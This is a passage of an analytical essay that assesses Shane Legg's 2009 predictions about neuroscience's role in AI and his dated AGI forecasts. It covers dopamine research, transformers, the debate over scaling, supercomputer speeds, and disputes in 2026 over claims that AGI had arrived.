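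The experts who told Legg that they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years have done only slightly better. Many laboratories have replicated the basic dopamine result, and there is now a plausible mechanism. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to switch on particular cells in the striatum of untrained mice. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped, even though the cells kept firing in between. A circuit that responds this way to changes in its input is computing something close to a temporal difference.

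Other results are harder to square with the theory:

- Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave mice the same pairing of a tone with sugar water either about every minute or about every ten minutes. The first group needed 94 pairings on average to learn and the second fewer than 9, so both took about the same total time. Someone could fit this to the standard model by choosing a different learning rate for each group, but the model gives no reason why the rates should differ tenfold.
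- Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, found that mice seemed to adjust their behaviour directly, without going through values. Dopamine set how much they learned from each attempt and did not act as the error itself.
- Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine responses in rats to surprises that had nothing to do with reward.

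Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either significantly improve the temporal difference account or abandon it. Costa is a party to the dispute, but the theory's defenders also make modest claims. Naoshige Uchida, whose laboratory found the circuit, says in Mesa's *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (2026) that other mechanisms also support reward learning. Neuroscientists in 2009 seem to have had the outline of one important part of the answer and mistaken it for most of the answer.

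AI did not have to wait for them. DeepMind built its Atari program on Q-learning without knowing whether the brain uses it.

### What filled the role of the cortex

Legg guessed that deep belief networks, slow feature analysis and similar methods would produce models powerful enough to stand in for the cortex. Researchers had largely dropped deep belief networks within a few years. Once they had fast graphics cards and large labelled datasets, they no longer needed to train one layer at a time and could train the whole network at once by backpropagation. This method works backwards from the final error to find how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts them all. Slow feature analysis and liquid computation stayed niche. Recurrent networks, Legg's earlier hope, did better and dominated work on language until about 2017.

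The breakthrough in computer vision came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network in an image-recognition contest. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15 percent of the images, against 26 percent for the runner-up. Convolutional networks are the strongest example of neuroscience supplying an algorithm for modern AI. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular places, and they later described others that respond to an edge anywhere within a small area. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network on this pattern in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one by backpropagation in 1989. The design did therefore come from the cortex, but the biology was half a century old by 2012, and the changes since then had been in data and hardware.

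Even the convolutional structure that engineers borrowed from the visual cortex has become less necessary. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020) showed that a network without this built-in structure does worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on hundreds of millions. With enough data, a network can learn what engineers had previously built in.

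That network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for translation. For each word, the network computes a query (the kind of information to look for in the text), a key (what queries are compared with) and a value (the information to pass on). It compares the word's query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the word "it" might put most of its weight on "trophy". The network repeats this process in dozens of layers. During training, a transformer processes all the words at once, while a recurrent network must process them one by one, so the transformer makes much better use of graphics cards.

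Hassabis and colleagues, writing in the same summer, trace attention in AI to research on how the eye and brain select parts of a scene. That fits some of the image systems they discuss, but it fits the translation work that led to the transformer less well. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who devised the attention mechanism for translation in 2014, later wrote in an email, which Andrej Karpathy published, that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which the translator's gaze moves back and forth between the two texts. The idea drew on human experience but required no knowledge of the brain. Yoshua Bengio suggested the name "attention" late in the writing.

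The methods Legg named did badly, but his general forecast of "hierarchical temporal generative models" did much better. A language model is clearly generative, since it learns by predicting the next piece of text. It is temporal in that it works on sequences, though it doesn't experience time passing as an animal does. It is less clearly hierarchical. Later layers often represent more abstract things than earlier ones, but nobody builds in the hierarchy of timescales that Legg seems to have had in mind. He also never mentioned predicting text. The likeness is an interpretation made with hindsight, and a sceptic could say that the description was loose enough to fit many possible successes.

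In 2010 Hassabis hoped neuroscience would reveal how to get from perception to concepts, but language models acquired a working command of concepts mostly from text. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he was surprised by how much understanding of the world they got this way.

Legg was also right to expect little from wiring diagrams alone. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. An American intelligence research agency funded the project in the hope of finding better algorithms for machine learning. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding et al., 2025) combines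 these recordings with the map to show that neurons that respond to similar features tend to connect to each other, which the wiring alone could not have revealed. The study also found this tendency in an ordinary artificial network after training, so AI already had the rule without anyone designing it in.

A wiring diagram can be more useful when researchers know what the circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a model with the wiring of a fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. The model predicted the behavior of many of the real cells. Legg may have been too dismissive on this point. But the purpose of a patch of cortex is much harder to identify, and so far this work has benefited neuroscience rather than AI.

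### The argument over scale

In his March 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision built their understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but programs that relied on search and learning overtook theirs as computers got faster. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their ideas of how minds work and build in only methods that let a machine discover such things.

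The conclusion is awkward, though not contradictory, coming from someone whose best-known algorithm, temporal difference learning, grew out of animal psychology. The algorithm is a general method that improves with more computing power and contains no knowledge of any particular task. The essay is a much stronger argument against copying what the brain has learned or evolved for particular purposes than against copying how it learns.

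DeepMind seems to have been slow to recognize how much scale mattered. Gwern Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, judged that the company expected to need the right algorithms for AGI, almost as if it were rebuilding a mammal's brain module by module. OpenAI was meanwhile betting on making one simple kind of model much bigger. Branwen was an outsider, though, and DeepMind's success with games would have kept it committed to its own approach whatever it thought about brains. DeepMind did catch up, and its *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, trained on more text, outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size.

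Supporters of neuroscience have since changed their argument. In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and colleagues (2023) pointed out that AI had become good at language and games but remained far behind animals at moving about in the world. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to behave like a real one. Beavers don't learn from trillions of words, so AI researchers still have to explain how they acquire their abilities. But AI's record in language is a reason to be cautious about assuming that engineers need to study beavers to pass the test.

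Legg now thinks current AI lacks abilities that neuroscientists have studied for decades. In a 2023 interview with Patel, he said that language models can learn within a conversation, which is a little like working memory, and can learn slowly from enormous amounts of training data. He said they lack something in between, like the episodic memory that lets people retain a single event. In December 2025, he told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that continual learning was another weakness. He suggested that a system might keep new information in a separate store and gradually train it into the main model.

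This is close to the theory of the hippocampus and cortex behind Atari replay. AI researchers have drawn on neuroscience for help with continual learning for some time. Hassabis and colleagues describe a 2017 algorithm that copies the way brains protect useful connections. After a network learns a task, the algorithm makes the connections that mattered most for it harder to change. This let a single network learn several games in turn without forgetting the earlier ones. Eight years later, Legg still counted continual learning among the things AI does badly.

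## How the dated forecasts have fared

Legg began predicting a date for AGI before he became interested in the brain. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in 2025, and a year later he said he had started in 1999. He told TIME that he made the forecast after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil published that year.

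Legg explained his reasoning, which he dated to around 2001, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. That growth would make algorithms that improve with scale more valuable, so Legg expected researchers to look for such algorithms and find them. Better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s developers would be able to train models on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he thought big things would start to happen then.

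In this argument, people serve only as a yardstick for the amount of data. Legg was recalling it more than twenty years later, when language models had made it look very good, so his account may be neater than his original reasoning. The 2009 post contains the half about computing power but not the half about data. Still, if his forecast had depended on neuroscience, a year of good news about reward learning should have moved the date earlier, but his most likely year stayed at 2025.

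### The curve behind the dates

In 2009 Legg replaced the single year with a probability distribution. His most likely year was still about 2025, his mean was 2028, and he was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The weight he gave to the 2030s made the mean later than the most likely year.

People who quote the forecast usually want the median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Legg didn't give one in the post, but his other numbers are enough to estimate it. He later described the distribution as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Write μ for the centre of that bell curve and σ for its width. Counting from the start of 2010, the most likely wait is 15 years and the mean wait is 18, so

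e^(μ − σ²) = 15 and e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median wait, e^μ, is then 16.9 years, which puts the median date near the end of 2026. About 57 percent of the probability falls before 2028, and the densest 90 percent runs from roughly 2018 to 2037. Legg gave almost exactly this range, so he probably had a similar curve in mind.

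Even 2025, the most likely year for AGI on this curve, has a probability of only about 7 percent, so the absence of AGI that year is weak evidence against the forecast.

Legg gave his well-known forecast of a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 in a 2011 interview on LessWrong. The interviewer had asked him for the years by which he would put the chance at 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress.

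| Chance that AGI has arrived | Curve fitted to the 2009 post | 2011 interview |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | late 2020 | 2018 |
| 50% | end of 2026 | 2028 |
| 90% | mid-2036 | 2050 |

At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was keeping the same mean and most likely year for his forecast. But his answers in the interview are much less confident. They imply a 10 percent chance that AGI comes after 2050, while the curve implies less than 1 percent. He may just have been answering in round numbers, but the difference matters because Carl Shulman had objected in 2009 to how narrow the range was.

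### Shulman's objection

Shulman doubted that most people with comparable ability and knowledge of AI and neuroscience would make similar predictions. He argued that Legg needed a good explanation of why others reached different conclusions to justify putting 90 percent on so short a period. The fitted curve leaves only about 8 percent for AGI arriving after mid-2037 or never.

Legg replied that he knew few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, cared about its use for AGI and also thought about trends like the growth of computing power. The few he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He conceded that there was probably selection bias in whom he asked and in who bothers to study all these areas. That is a large concession, since people may study this combination of subjects because they already expect AGI soon.

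According to Shulman, Josh Tenenbaum objected specifically to the 90 percent figure. Legg's low opinion of cognitive science explains why he gave the objection little weight, but it doesn't explain why Tenenbaum was wrong about the date. Other informed people were even further off. In a survey of 26 contributors to *Managing Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno Innovations*, a volume backed by the US National Science Foundation, the median date for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085.

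Expert opinion has since moved much closer to Legg's view. He told TIME that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had both thought his prediction pretty crazy, but by 2023 both expected human-level AI within five to twenty years. This supports his central date more than the width of his range. If AGI arrives in 2027, Legg will have picked a good date, but Shulman could still argue that nobody in 2009 had grounds for 90 percent confidence.

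Legg may have become a little less sure. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an online list of expert forecasts, lists his 2023 estimate of an 80 percent chance that AGI would arrive before 2037. His 2009 curve implies a chance of about 88 percent, given that AGI had not arrived by 2023.

### How people misquote the dates

The *Shane Legg* entry on Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists 2018 as his predicted date and marks it incorrect. But 2018 was the early end of the range he gave in 2009, and in the 2011 interview that the entry cites, he gave AGI only a 10 percent chance of arriving by then. The entry also attributes a sentence to him that does not appear in the interview.

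Other accounts give the right date but misstate the statistics. Fortune (2025) reported that Legg had for decades called 2028 his "median forecast", but in 2009 it was his mean, and he first gave it as a median in 2011. According to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an AI-generated profile, he gave even odds in 2009 of "minimal AGI" by 2028, but his post that year contains neither those odds nor that term. This mistake does more harm than the others because it hides a change in what he is forecasting.

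### Computing power and "proto-AGI"

In 2009 Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020, as measured by LINPACK, a benchmark that times a computer as it solves a huge system of equations. (Al Fin reported this as a prediction that such machines would be "commonplace" by then.) In November 2020 the leader on the Top500 list, which ranks supercomputers by this benchmark, was Japan's Fugaku, at 4.4 × 10^17. The American machine Frontier passed 10^18 in June 2022. Legg's figure was a little over double the actual speed, and his date was about eighteen months early. The top speed had grown roughly 250-fold over the decade, so this was a good result for a ten-year forecast, especially as people had told him in both 1990 and 2000 that the growth could not continue for another decade.

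He also thought 10^20 calculations a second was likely before 2030. On the same list this looks doubtful, since the leader at the end of 2025 managed only 1.8 × 10^18. But LINPACK requires high-precision arithmetic, and neural networks can use lower precision. By that measure, which matters more for AI, the computing power came early. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips, each capable on paper of about 10^15 lower-precision calculations a second, for a total of 10^20.

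On 31 December 2011 Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019, separate systems had learned versions of each ability. Neural networks recognised images and speech, OpenAI had trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube, and its language model GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph. The closest match to the forecast came in 2022 with DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. But Gato was more than two years late and could not process sound. It had learned its games and movements mostly by imitating other programs, and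 it usually needed further training to pick up a new task. The forecast missed, though not by much, since transformers dated from 2017 and a determined team might have built something similar by the deadline.

In the 2011 interview, Legg was asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. At that point, he said, "we'll be getting close". DeepMind's 2015 Atari program met the first condition, but its developers trained a new network for each game, so nothing carried over. Gato used one network for all its tasks and still transferred only a little between them. The milestone is a poor test of the forecast because it is hard to say when anyone passed it.

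### The main forecast in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 Legg again gave a 50 percent chance by 2028, but for a more carefully defined target, minimal AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

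He also proposed a test for minimal AGI. The system must first pass a full set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then search for a weak point, and it passes if they find none after months of searching. A system that first met the standard in late 2027 could therefore not pass until 2028.

Legg did not define "roughly human level" in the 2009 post, and in 2011 he called "human level" a rather vague term because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. His wording fits either something like minimal AGI, in which case his forecast has barely moved in sixteen years, or full AGI, in which case his central date has slipped from the late 2020s to the early 2030s.

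The definition became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a definition or a test. It also reports Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

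Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the same interview, says he still gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028. He also thought Astra fell short of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. The new institute, which Legg helps direct, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. That definition is closer to his full AGI than to the minimal AGI he was forecasting.

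The Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, gives some support to his view of Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for Astra. Astra therefore fails on about four projects in five, which leaves it some way from doing most valuable cognitive work. The index is a less suitable test of minimal AGI, since most people couldn't do a professional architect's or animator's job either. The speed of the rise probably matters more for Legg's forecast than the current scores.

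In posts on 25 November 2026, Legg raised his probability of AGI before 2028 to 65 percent. This is far higher than the roughly 14 percent his old curve would give today, updated only for the fact that AGI has not arrived. The curve placed half its probability before early December 2026 and another 7 points between then and the start of 2028, and 7 is about 14 percent of the remaining 50. With the same update, its median would now fall in 2031.

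Going from 14 percent to 65 percent multiplies the odds by about eleven. Part of that increase may come from the easier target, and the rest must come from what Legg has seen AI do since 2009. The new figure is therefore a new forecast, based on much better evidence, that happens to point to nearly the same years, rather than the old forecast coming true on schedule.

Legg expects to be blamed if 2028 passes without AGI. Imagining the complaint in 2023, he told Patel, "Come on, I said 50% chance." One outcome can't refute a 50 percent forecast, though a miss would count more against a 65 percent forecast.

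Legg also predicted in 2009 that when AGI happened, sceptics would deny it. In September 2026 Legg himself was arguably the best-known person saying that AGI had not arrived. His prediction about sceptics can hardly fail, because somebody will deny almost anything, and a denial is not evidence that AGI is here.
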